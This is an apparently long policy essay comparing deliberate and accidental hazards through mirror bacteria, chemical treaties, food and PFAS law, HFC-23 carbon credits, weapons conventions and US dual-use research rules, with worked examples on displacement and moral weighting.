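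Penalties deter people less when they expect to escape them. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award extra damages only when the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The traditional calculation divides the harm by the probability of liability. If a company does $10 million of damage and courts hold such companies liable one time in four, it should pay $40 million. The extra $30 million compensates for concealment, so a factory that secretly dumps its waste at night should pay it even if it bears no malice.

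Lawsuits are a poor deterrent against the largest harms. At the $6.5 million per death that Robinson and colleagues recommended, a virus that killed 10,000 people would do $65 billion of damage. Hardly any laboratory could pay even a hundredth of that, so the threat of being sued would be much the same whether its virus might kill 100 people or 10,000. Regulators have to act before the harm occurs, through licences, inspections and funding, and they can only do so if they know the project exists.

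### Mirror bacteria: builders who stopped

The best documented case of people giving up a hazard they had chosen to develop is mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many biological molecules could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known life builds its DNA from only one form and its proteins from only one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form for each. Immune systems and natural predators recognize molecules partly by shape, so they might fail to stop it.

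In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in many species, including humans, and spread irreversibly through ecosystems. Some of the 38 authors had made creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal, and most had initially doubted that the risk was serious. The group recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Two of the authors later wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research with that goal had halted. Several American funders have confirmed that they won't support it, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus reported in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group was known to be working on mirror organisms, although the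 EU, the US and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

The case fits the argument well. The builders were identifiable, they understood the science better than any regulator, and they stopped without a law requiring it. But they gave up unusually little by stopping. Adamala and colleagues explain that mirror molecules may make useful drugs, and that chemists can produce them without a mirror bacterium. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author, told BBC Science Focus that this makes the debate easier than it is for other technologies, because the useful part and the dangerous part are separate. The builders also had no finished product to withdraw. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organization RAND, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate that mirror life is perhaps 10 to 30 years away from being created.

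Scientists agree less where the useful and dangerous parts of the research overlap. They disagree, for example, about whether anyone should build a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. It would be a major step towards a mirror bacterium, but it might also simplify the manufacture of mirror drugs. The halt may not last. The United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that further progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and increase the range of people who might try.

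How much harm the halt prevented is also uncertain. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks that the evidence that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems is weak and that several common antibiotics should work on them. If he is right, stopping this hazard prevented little harm, even though it was easy to do.

### Secret programmes, rivals and defenders

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows that a deliberate hazard can be hard to stop. Such weapons have been banned internationally since the 1970s, but according to an article in Think Global Health, the Soviet Union pursued them in secret, as South Africa did in the 1980s. The programme had an identifiable maker, the Soviet government, which used its knowledge of the work to hide it, as it did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. Outsiders who couldn't prove what was happening had little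 chance of imposing a penalty. A factory's owners can also conceal a by-product, but only once they know about it, and an inspector may discover it before they do.

Even a builder who stops openly may achieve little if somebody else carries on. Displacement is the share of a prevented hazard that returns because another actor builds it or the same actor finds another way. If three laboratories are competing to make the same virus, closing one may only change which of them publishes first. If the replacement is less careful, displacement can exceed 100%, and the closure makes things worse. Amodei (2026) argues similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI, which his company Anthropic develops, would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Builders have an obvious motive to overestimate displacement, though they may still be right.

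Delay can be treated the same way. Over a ten-year period with a constant yearly risk, postponing a hazard by two years averts a fifth of the harm, as much as stopping it permanently with 80% displacement. Pausing a project may also delay the hazard by far less than the length of the pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that if an AI developer paused one part of its work for six weeks while continuing its other research, this would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days.

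Stopping the first builder can prevent hazards beyond that builder's own. Adamala and colleagues warn that others could copy the methods for making a mirror bacterium, perhaps without the safeguards. If the first laboratory's publication would lead two more to build equally dangerous bacteria, stopping the first early averts three times the risk from its own bacterium. Another team is probably most likely to take a stopped team's place when several already have the method, and least likely when only one is close to discovering it.

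Deliberate projects also have defenders. A laboratory's staff, sponsor and perhaps customers all lose something if it closes, while the people it endangers may not know it exists. By contrast, nobody lobbies to keep a by-product such as smog for its own sake. If a cheap filter removes the by-product, the owners can keep the product and have little reason to object.

Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, show both the advantage and its limits. Manufacturers wanted a coolant and gained nothing from damaging the ozone layer. Some disputed the science at first, but substitutes let them keep selling coolants, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases down. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so displacement can be a problem with side effects too. Think Global Health cites the case as one where policymakers acted only after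 the damage, which is common when nobody is looking for a hazard. Leaded petrol was harder to stop because the lead was the product, and the industry defended it for decades.

None of this shows that deliberate hazards are generally easier or harder to stop. That depends on how much the makers would give up by stopping, who could replace them and whether anyone can check that they have stopped, so it has to be estimated case by case.

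### Two hazards and one budget

An invented example shows how these considerations fit together. A laboratory keeps an enhanced virus, and an industrial by-product that nobody wanted could contaminate a city's water. Analysts think each has a 1% chance per year of killing 10,000 people, so for each

expected deaths per year = 0.01 × 10,000 = 100

They then learn that the laboratory's sponsor has paid for five more years of work, with more staff and more samples in storage. They judge that this doubles the virus's yearly chance of causing a disaster to 2%, which raises its expected toll to 200. (The change is legitimate only if the original 1% didn't already assume that the work would continue.)

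An official now proposes a weight of 2 for the virus because deliberate hazards are more likely to cause harm, which would raise its score to 400. But the estimate already rose from 1% to 2% because of that higher likelihood, so the official is counting it twice. If the sponsor withdrew its money, the probability would return to 1% and the two risks would again be equal, but the weight would still give the virus a score of 200 against the by-product's 100. An official who thinks 2% is too low should argue for a higher probability, such as 3%, instead of adding a weight.

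The scores so far measure only the size of each risk. Suppose the same budget could cut the virus's risk by 20% or the by-product's by 15%. It would avert 40 deaths a year if spent on the laboratory (20% of 200) or 15 if spent on the factory (15% of 100), so the laboratory comes first.

Displacement can reverse this ranking. If another team takes up the work and half of the risk removed at the laboratory returns, the budget averts only 20 deaths there, which is still more than the 15 at the factory. If three quarters returns, it averts 10 and the factory comes first, even though the deliberate hazard is still twice as large as the accidental one and responds better to the money before displacement is counted.

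Someone might want to rank the virus first anyway, on moral grounds. The weight that would make the two hazards tie is

break-even weight = 15 ÷ [40 × (1 − share displaced)]

| Share displaced | Deaths averted at the laboratory | Deaths averted at the factory | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 15 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |
| 62.5% | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| 75% | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
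| 90% | 4 | 15 | 3.75 |

With three quarters displaced, the laboratory ranks first only if its deaths have a moral weight above 1.5. The official's mistaken weight of 2, which no one had supported with a moral argument, would have raised the laboratory's 10 to 20 and moved the budget there, losing five expected lives a year.

A weight above 1.5 is hard to justify with the moral arguments, because most of them concern intended harm. In the earlier example, theft and deliberate release accounted for only a tenth of the virus's expected deaths. If the same is true here and the weight applies only to those deaths, it has to be more than 6, because 0.9 + (0.1 × 6) = 1.5.

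The table also shows that the ranking depends heavily on the displacement estimate, which is often the least certain number. An analyst who thinks 50% and 75% are equally likely should expect the budget to avert 15 deaths at the laboratory, the same as at the factory. Finding out which figure is right before spending the money would raise the expected total to 17.5, because the budget would avert 20 deaths at the laboratory if the answer is 50%, and 15 at the factory if it is 75%. The information is therefore worth 2.5 lives a year, before counting the cost of obtaining it. The factory's figure needs the same scrutiny. If production moved elsewhere and offset a fifth of the factory's reduction, the budget would avert 12 deaths there, and the break-even weight in the 75% case would fall to 1.2.

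The example supports counting each reason only once. Facts about the makers, such as their funding and likely replacements, belong in the estimates. If someone still wants the deliberate hazard to count for more, they are adding a moral weight. That weight should have its own line, with a number and a reason, so that people who disagree can change it without redoing the estimates.

American courts already keep a separate line of this kind, because they can award punitive damages on top of compensation for the loss. Landes and Posner found in the 1980s that these awards appeared to be rare except in cases of intentional wrongdoing. *Reconciling Punitive Damages with Tort Law's Normative Framework* (2011) treats them as an explicit charge for the extra moral harm of an intentional loss, whereas Polinsky and Shavell would base them mainly on the chance that the injurer escapes liability. Both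 reasons can produce the same sum, but only the first is a moral weight, so an official who doubles a hazard's score should explain why.

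## Chemicals and food: how regulators separate products from by-products

Hexachlorobenzene is listed twice in the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on poisons that persist in the environment, build up in living things and travel across borders. One entry covers companies that make the chemical on purpose, and the other covers processes that release it unintentionally. Governments have different duties in the two cases, but toxicity can't explain the difference because the molecule is equally toxic however it is produced. One source might be cheaper to control or easier to prove, or its owners might deserve more blame. The same possible explanations apply to several divisions in American law.

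### One poison on two lists

The *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention, 2020; text as revised in 2019) has separate rules for intentional and unintentional production. Article 3, on intentional production, requires governments to eliminate the production and use of chemicals listed in Annex A, apart from specified exemptions. They must restrict those in Annex B, such as DDT, which countries may still use against disease-carrying insects. Article 5, on unintentional production, requires governments to reduce total releases of Annex C chemicals from human activity, with the goal of "continuing minimization and, where feasible, ultimate elimination".

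Hexachlorobenzene was once a pesticide, and manufacturers also used it to make fireworks, ammunition and dyes. According to *Chemical profile Hexachlorobenzene*, from Australia's national scheme for industrial chemicals (IChEMS), it has no known commercial use there now and forms only while companies make products from other chemicals. Australia's remaining problem therefore falls under Article 5 of the Stockholm Convention. According to the convention's website, Annex C also lists PCBs, which companies used to make as insulating fluids for electrical equipment, and dioxins, which have never been a commercial product.

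Article 5 is much less strict than a ban. A government has to estimate the country's releases, write an action plan and review its strategies every five years. It must require the "best available techniques" at new sources in the categories its plan selects, but need only promote them at existing sources. A technique counts as available if the industry can adopt it under economically and technically viable conditions, considering its costs and advantages.

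Feasibility explains most of this difference. UNEP's *What are UPOPs?* explains that the unintended pollutants form when organic matter and chlorine burn incompletely, or when factories make other chemicals. A government can end the production of a pesticide by closing a few plants, and farmers can buy something else. To eliminate every trace of dioxin, the government would have to prevent house fires. On Learned Hand's test, the burden of ending pesticide production is usually small compared with the harm, while the burden of eliminating dioxin has no obvious limit.

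The treaty's exceptions also depend more on cost and exposure than on intent. A government may let a company make hexachlorobenzene on purpose if the company converts it into another chemical inside a closed system at one site, because hardly any should reach people or the environment. The treaty has no such exception for making PCBs, but it gave governments until 2025 to take old PCB equipment out of use, presumably because replacing transformers takes time and money.

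Blame explains the split less well. The treaty's "unintentional" production seems to include by-products that a company knows about but doesn't want. A plant operator who has measured the hexachlorobenzene in his waste, and could fit a cheap filter, still comes under Article 5. By the definition used here, his hazard is deliberate because he knows about it and carries on. If the negotiators had wanted to divide producers by blame, they would have put him with the pesticide makers.

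Ease of proof also matters, and it can favour either products or by-products. A pesticide maker has customers and sales records, whereas governments must estimate by-products source by source. In 2020, Switzerland proposed adding brominated dioxins, which nobody makes on purpose, to Annex C. The treaty's expert committee deferred a decision in 2025, and experts called for more monitoring and research, according to the BRS Conventions' *Experts defer decision on new dioxins*. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Stockholm Convention POPs Review Committee 22* shows that the proposal was on the committee's agenda again in 2026. New pesticides can also wait years for a decision, so this case doesn't show that by-products generally take longer.

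Intent is harder to prove when the toxic chemical is inside a product, because a laboratory can measure how much is there but not whether the manufacturer added it deliberately. If a dye contains hexachlorobenzene as an "unintentional trace contaminant", the treaty treats that quantity as unlisted, but the exemption would not cover the same quantity if it had been added on purpose. For short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, the treaty ends the exemption once they make up 1% or more of a mixture by weight.

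### Added poisons and natural ones

American food law instead distinguishes added substances from inherent ones. Under section 402(a)(1) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Adulterated food*, a food is adulterated if it contains a poisonous substance that "may render it injurious to health". If the substance is not added, the food is adulterated only if the quantity would "ordinarily" make it injurious. Open Casebook's *Composition* therefore teaches law students to determine first whether a substance is added or inherent.

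The "may" test for added substances is easy to meet. In *United States v. Lexington Mill* (1914), a case about bleached flour under an earlier statute with similar wording, the Supreme Court said the government had to show that the flour might injure some of the people likely to eat it, including children, old people and the sick. Potatoes naturally contain solanine, which is toxic in large amounts. If the solanine in a particular variety made one eater in 10,000 ill, it would not ordinarily be injurious, so growers could probably sell the potatoes. A company that added the same amount of solanine to its crisps would probably be breaking the law.

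Lawyers have argued about what "added" means since the first federal food law of 1906. In *United States v. Forty Barrels and Twenty Kegs of Coca-Cola* (1916), the company argued that the caffeine in its syrup was part of the formula, so nobody had added it. As *Adulteration and Misbranding Under 1906 Act* explains, the Supreme Court answered that the makers had added the ingredients together to produce the syrup. On that reading, caffeine counts as added in cola, although it is natural in coffee.

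A substance can also count as "added" when nobody meant to put it in food. In *United States v. Anderson Seafoods* (1980), a federal appeals court considered swordfish containing mercury from both industrial pollution and natural sources. It held that if people had introduced part of the mercury, the law treated all of it as added. Food law therefore applies its stricter standard to by-products as well as deliberate ingredients, whereas the Stockholm Convention treats by-products more leniently than deliberate products. Because the food statute separates human sources from natural ones, it is poor evidence that regulators consider deliberate hazards worse than side effects.

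Feasibility does matter elsewhere in the statute. Where manufacturers need an added poison or can't avoid it, section 406 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set a limit, taking into account how far they could avoid it. Feasibility is also part of the reason natural poisons get the gentler test, since a strict one would rule out many ordinary foods.

People have eaten potatoes for centuries, and someone would probably have noticed if they often made people ill. A new additive has no such record, so it makes sense to demand less proof of harm before stopping it. But this argument is about novelty, so it would apply equally to a newly discovered fruit. It is also weaker for slow harms like cancer, which people can easily fail to connect with a familiar food.

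### Accidents, fraud and attacks on food

Two further sets of federal rules separate contamination by motive. Under the FDA's 2015 rules on preventive controls, a food manufacturer lists the hazards it knows about or could reasonably foresee, such as salmonella or metal fragments. It then considers how severe each would be and how likely it is without controls. The FDA's 2016 rule on intentional adulteration covers acts meant to cause widespread harm to public health, including terrorism. For each step in its process, the manufacturer considers how many people a contaminant could hurt, how easily someone could reach the food, and whether an attacker could succeed. It must allow for an attacker who works there.

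The second assessment omits threat from the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, so the manufacturer doesn't have to estimate how likely an attack is. That is reasonable, because food manufacturers have no intelligence services and even governments struggle to estimate that likelihood. But a manufacturer can't use the two assessments to decide whether to spend its next $100,000 on locks or on salmonella tests, because the first roughly estimates how much harm to expect, while the second estimates only how bad the harm would be if somebody attempted an attack.

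The intentional adulteration rule also exempts most businesses with sales of less than $10 million a year, because someone who wants to poison thousands of people would probably target a larger plant.

The FDA's treatment of fraud shows that it divides food hazards by whether someone intended to hurt people, which concerns how a hazard is used, rather than by whether someone introduced the contaminant deliberately. In 2008, Chinese milk suppliers were found to have added melamine, an industrial chemical, to diluted milk so that tests would overstate its protein. About 300,000 children fell ill and at least six died. The suppliers added the melamine on purpose, but their aim was to make money, and the FDA covers this kind of fraud under its preventive controls rules, together with accidents.

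The FDA's reason for this arrangement was practical and did not depend on who deserves more blame. Fraudsters tend to repeat schemes that make money, so a manufacturer can learn from past cases and test what it buys. A poisoner inside the factory may act only once, so restricting access to open vats is a better defence.

### PFAS that somebody meant to add

Several American states have passed laws against "intentionally added" PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals that help products resist water, grease and stains. Minnesota's statute, Amara's Law, covers PFAS that a manufacturer deliberately adds during production and wants to remain in the finished product to perform a specific function. Maine's definition also requires a function or desired quality, but includes substances that form when the added PFAS break down. Both laws use a purpose test, as some weapons treaties do, so a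 manufacturer who merely knows that the factory's water has left PFAS in its fabric has not intentionally added them.

Minnesota already bans intentionally added PFAS in products such as carpets, cookware, cosmetics and dental floss, and a broader ban begins on 1 January 2032, according to Mondaq's *Important Year-End Developments in PFAS State Law*. Maine has postponed its general ban from 2030 to 2032, the law firm Pillsbury reports. A newer New Mexico law phases out several kinds of product, including food packaging and firefighting foam, according to Manufacturing Dive (2026).

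The best argument for limiting these laws to intentionally added PFAS is that companies can feasibly comply. PFAS are now common in water, soil and recycled materials, so a limit of zero could make a company liable for pollution it didn't cause and can't remove. A company that adds PFAS to frying pans can stop adding them, although there may not yet be a good substitute for PFAS in some medical devices.

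Proof is a weaker justification, because a manufacturer often doesn't know what its suppliers added. A jacket maker may buy zips from a firm that buys the coating from another. Minnesota originally required manufacturers to report intentionally added PFAS by 1 January 2026. It moved the deadline to July and then to 15 September, and companies could apply for an extension to 14 December. Fox Rothschild's *Minnesota Amends PFAS Reporting Requirements by Limiting Scope, Extending Deadline* (2026) lists reasons the state would accept for an extension, including overseas suppliers and incomplete supplier disclosures. An amendment in June 2026 excluded products made before July 2023 from the reporting requirement. Maine dropped its initial notification requirement, according to Pillsbury's *Minnesota Extends Initial PFAS Deadline* (2026).

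How a purpose test applies to by-products can also be disputed. Manufacturers strengthen some plastic containers by treating them with fluorine gas, which can create PFAS in the plastic. A manufacturer could argue that it wanted strong containers and added no PFAS. The test also encourages wilful blindness, because companies have little reason to question their suppliers if the answers might bring their products under the law.

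California's laws on plant-based food packaging and on textiles combine an intent test with a measurement. They cover products to which a manufacturer intentionally added PFAS, and also any product with at least 100 parts per million of organic fluorine, a sign of PFAS. The limit for textiles falls to 50 parts per million in January 2027. Once a product reaches the limit, the law applies even if the PFAS got there by accident, so the state doesn't have to find out what the company intended. Accidental traces below the limit remain legal, which keeps most of the benefit of the intent test.

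### HFC-23: plants that made waste in order to destroy it

HCFC-22 was one of the coolants that replaced chlorofluorocarbons. Making it also produces a waste gas, HFC-23, which most plants in developing countries released into the air. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to the figure governments used in the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

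The treaty let companies earn credits for cutting emissions and sell them to polluters elsewhere, who could then emit more. Plants in developing countries did this through the Clean Development Mechanism. Each credit stood for a tonne of carbon dioxide, so burning one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits. An incinerator cost around $13.6 million to install and about $35,000 a year to run (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*). By July 2015, 19 projects had earned 540 million credits.

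Operators can change how much HFC-23 a plant produces by adjusting the process. Typical rates are between 1.5% and 4% of the HCFC-22 output. For a plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year,

credits = 10,000 × waste rate × 11,700

At a waste rate of 1.5% the plant earns about 1.76 million credits, and at 3% it earns 3.51 million. At €10 a credit, running the plant less cleanly brings in an extra €17.5 million a year.

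The mechanism's officials anticipated this. They paid for waste only up to a rate of 3% or the plant's own lowest rate in the early 2000s, whichever was lower. They also limited how much HCFC-22 production could count and excluded new plants. But Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), which examined 19 projects, found that plants were treating the limits as targets. Waste rates had varied a good deal before the scheme, but under it eleven plants ran at or just above the highest rate that earned credits. One plant cut or stopped production when it reached its annual limit and resumed on the first day of the next crediting year.

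The strongest evidence came from two plants that had used up their allowance and temporarily could not earn money from HFC-23. Both produced much less of it per tonne of product during that time, and one cut its rate to 1.1%. These were only two of more than 160 monitoring periods, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for both plants to produce less waste just when the payments stopped.

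Munnings and colleagues dispute how much damage this did. They studied 12 projects, 11 of them in China, and concluded that the mechanism probably had little effect on total emissions. The limits were fixed while demand for HCFC-22 was growing, so many plants destroyed more gas than they received credit for, which roughly offset the unearned credits. This result depends on how much gas the plants would have released without the scheme, which is very uncertain. The projections that Munnings and colleagues used for developing countries in 2013 range from 3,400 to 17,800 tonnes. Their finding concerns total emissions, so plants could still have produced extra waste for money.

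The Russian evidence is stronger. Russia took part in Joint Implementation, a parallel scheme for industrialized countries in which the host government could approve projects and issue credits itself. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, describe four plants at two sites. Some destroyed HFC-23, and others destroyed sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), which is about twice as potent. Two of the three projects at first used the Clean Development Mechanism's limits, and the third never had any. In June 2011 the two projects dropped the limits and applied the change back to January 2010.

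Waste rose abruptly at all four plants as soon as extra waste could earn extra credits, and it stayed high. Most of the increase came from more waste per unit of useful product, not from growing sales. At one plant, waste SF6 rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9%, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate the excess at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66 to 79% of those issued while no limits applied. At the mid-2011 price of more than €10 per credit, the excess would be worth around €300 million, but the price later fell below €1, so the plants may have earned far less.

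Auditors didn't prevent it. According to the original project documents, the two sites were already destroying some of their HFC-23 before the scheme began, which would have reduced the credits due, but according to the revised documents they had destroyed none. One auditing firm confirmed the original version, and another confirmed the revised one.

The extra gas did little direct harm because the plants burned it. The harm came from the credits (Yeo, 2015, *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*). If a plant makes an unnecessary tonne of HFC-23 and destroys it, the atmosphere is no better off, but somebody else gets permission to emit 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Normally the host country would have to make up the difference, but Russia had allowances to spare because its emissions had fallen so far since the Soviet collapse.

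Neither scheme had a rule about intent, but both assumed that HFC-23 was a by-product nobody would make for its own sake, and the payments made that assumption false. Plant operators had merely known that they produced the gas, but they now seem to have wanted to produce it, while still handling it and officially recording it as waste. Companies could exploit a priority list in a similar way. A company would gain by calling an ingredient an impurity if deliberate hazards were penalized, or by producing more of a by-product if it were paid to clean it up.

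In response, New Zealand barred HFC-23 credits from its carbon market starting in December 2012, and the European Union did the same after April 2013. The Clean Development Mechanism lowered the maximum waste rate eligible for credits to 1%, which changes the incentive for the plant in the example.

| Waste rate | HFC-23 destroyed (tonnes a year) | Credits with no limit | Credits with a 1% limit |
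|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.17 million | 1.17 million |
| 1.5% | 150 | 1.76 million | 1.17 million |
| 3% | 300 | 3.51 million | 1.17 million |

With the limit, the plant gains nothing by letting its waste rate rise above 1%, and regulators don't need to know what caused the rate. The plant could still make more HCFC-22 than it can sell, so the rule also needs to limit production.

Without credits, plants had little reason to keep their incinerators running. An official at China's Clean Development Mechanism Fund warned that plants would stop destroying HFC-23 if the trade in credits ended. Climate Control News' *China threatens to vent* reported the warning as a ransom demand. A plant that switched off a working incinerator would have been knowingly releasing the gas to save a very small running cost.

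In 2016 governments agreed to require the destruction of HFC-23 instead of paying for it. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, requires countries that have joined it to destroy the gas from their plants "to the extent practicable" from 2020. As in the Stockholm Convention, the duty for a by-product depends on what is feasible. Checking compliance requires measuring the gas itself. Stanley and colleagues (2020) found from air samples that global HFC-23 emissions reached a record in 2018, although China and India, the main producers, had reported cutting theirs almost to nothing.

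## Weapons treaties and dual-use research: tests of purpose and tests of risk

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but armies have also used it to kill people, at Ypres in 1915 and in Syria a century later. Scientists can detect unreported HFC-23 by sampling the air, but measurement helps less with chlorine, because the gas in a bomb is the same as the gas at a waterworks. Treaty negotiators therefore defined chemical and biological weapons largely by purpose. This test works reasonably well for armies but badly for laboratories whose staff have a good purpose and know that what they are making is dangerous. American officials have rewritten their own test several times since 2012 to deal with such laboratories.

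### Weapons defined by what they are for

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. Law enforcement is also permitted, so police may use tear gas on rioters, although soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing, stockpiling or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This test depends less on the owner's intent, since an outsider can ask whether a stock is justified without knowing what its owner wants.

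Both definitions cover substances that the negotiators had never heard of. The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret, weren't on the chemical convention's lists of controlled substances when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The convention already banned them as weapons, and governments added them to the lists the following year.

The quantity of a chemical agent is useful evidence of its purpose. Testing gas masks takes very little nerve agent, so a government with many tonnes of it can't plausibly say it is for testing masks. The purpose of keeping germs is harder to judge, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a single vial. The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for years.

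Accidents are the main thing that tests of purpose miss. Suppose two laboratories keep samples of the same contagious virus, one to develop a vaccine and the other to develop a weapon. Only the second breaks the Biological Weapons Convention, although a leak from either would start the same epidemic. The distinction makes sense for governments that want to prevent germ warfare, since the second laboratory is much more likely to release its virus on purpose. A priority list that also covers accidents would need to include both laboratories.

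A 1995 protocol on blinding lasers comes closer to the doctrine of double effect than either convention. Its members may not use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The ban doesn't cover blindness caused incidentally by lawful uses of lasers, such as measuring distances or disabling an enemy's optical equipment. If a rangefinder and a purpose-built weapon each blinded 50 soldiers, only the use of the weapon would break the ban.

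The difficulty of compliance probably explains this better than a view about blame does. Modern armies depend on laser rangefinders, and few had come to depend on weapons for blinding people. The protocol also requires members to take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people with other lasers, so it resembles the Stockholm Convention in banning the product and requiring members to reduce the by-product where feasible.

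The protocol has gaps that a designer could exploit. It restricts only the use and transfer of the weapons, so a country may still build them. It covers only weapons meant to blind the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses, which arguably leaves out a weapon meant for people looking through binoculars. A manufacturer might also call a weapon an anti-sensor device while knowing that soldiers look through the sights it is aimed at.

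### Mousepox and bird flu

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but its results could also be used to cause serious harm. In 2001, Australian scientists reported that they had altered a mouse virus while trying to make a contraceptive to control mouse plagues. The altered virus unexpectedly killed mice, including some that had been vaccinated against the ordinary virus. It posed no direct threat to people, but other scientists worried that somebody might try the same idea on a human disease.

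This project would have passed a purpose test at every stage, because controlling pests is a peaceful aim. It might also have passed a foreseeability test, unless experts could have predicted the result. Once the result was published, any team repeating the work could have foreseen the outcome.

In the bird flu experiments that caused a dispute in 2011, by contrast, the researchers got the result they were looking for. H5N1 influenza had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread between mammals through the air. Each produced a virus that spread this way between ferrets. In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details. The board changed its advice after seeing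 revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012.

Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that H5N1 researchers voluntarily paused their work until January 2013 so that scientists and officials could discuss the risks. Supporters thought the experiments would help health agencies recognize dangerous strains in nature. Critics doubted that this benefit was worth the chance of the virus escaping.

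Both sides could agree that the purpose was peaceful. The teams' ultimate aim was to prepare for a pandemic, and their immediate aim was to make a virus that spread between mammals. The weapons conventions restrict work mostly according to its ultimate aim, so they permit this work if its scale is reasonable. A rule based on the immediate aim would restrict it. A purpose test for research therefore has to specify which aim counts, though even a test of the immediate aim would not have covered the mousepox work.

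### American rules from 2012 to 2025

The United States published its first general policy on dual-use research in March 2012, during the H5N1 dispute. It covered 15 pathogens and toxins, and seven effects, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible. Federal agencies had to review work on a listed agent if it produced, aimed to produce, or could reasonably be expected to produce one of these effects. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), an agency could then require a plan to reduce the risk, and if milder measures weren't enough, the government could classify the research or stop funding it.

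The test already combined effect, purpose and foreseeability, but only for agents on the list, which didn't include mousepox. The funding requirements introduced in 2013 covered H5N1 and 14 other agents. *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) reports that the changes pleased many people but not some advocates of tougher oversight.

Under separate rules for H5N1 studies, also from 2013, the health department would fund the work only if the virus that researchers planned to make could arise through natural evolution. This is one of the few official tests based directly on what human effort adds. A virus that might evolve anyway adds less to the world's dangers than one that would never exist without the laboratory, though making it in a laboratory could still cause an epidemic decades earlier.

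In 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Funding resumed under a 2017 framework that required a health department panel to weigh the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments before they were funded. Two scientists writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists thought the framework's principles were reasonable but its review process needed strengthening.

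The 2017 framework applied to research that experts could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use an "enhanced" potential pandemic pathogen. Viruses found in nature didn't count as enhanced, however dangerous they were. Strains that a company had altered to produce a vaccine didn't count either, and neither did changes that occurred during surveillance of natural outbreaks. These exceptions made purpose part of the test again, because if two laboratories made similar changes to a virus, only the one without a vaccine project would need the panel's approval.

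A grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, showed a problem with relying on what experiments are expected to do. In October 2021 a senior official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, told Congress that mice in one experiment had become sicker with an altered bat coronavirus than with the original. He called this an unexpected result, "as opposed to something that the researchers set out to do", but that distinction didn't help in deciding what should happen next. He also said the viruses were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have become it. NIH had decided in advance that the 2017 framework didn't apply, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. It had required EcoHealth to report certain signs of enhancement immediately, and it said EcoHealth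 had failed to do so, which EcoHealth disputed.

Critics have long argued that the rules from 2014 to 2024 failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). One likely cause is that the rules relied on the laboratory and its funder to decide whether research needed extra review, though both wanted it to go ahead.

The Biden administration replaced the older rules in May 2024 with a policy that covered many more pathogens. Its test was whether a listed outcome was "reasonably anticipated", meaning that experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They didn't have to be confident that it would happen, but outcomes that were technically possible and highly unlikely didn't count. Because the test depended on what experts in general would foresee, a researcher couldn't escape it by being naive or optimistic. Zimmer and Mueller (2024)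 reported in The New York Times that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public wouldn't get detailed information about risky projects.

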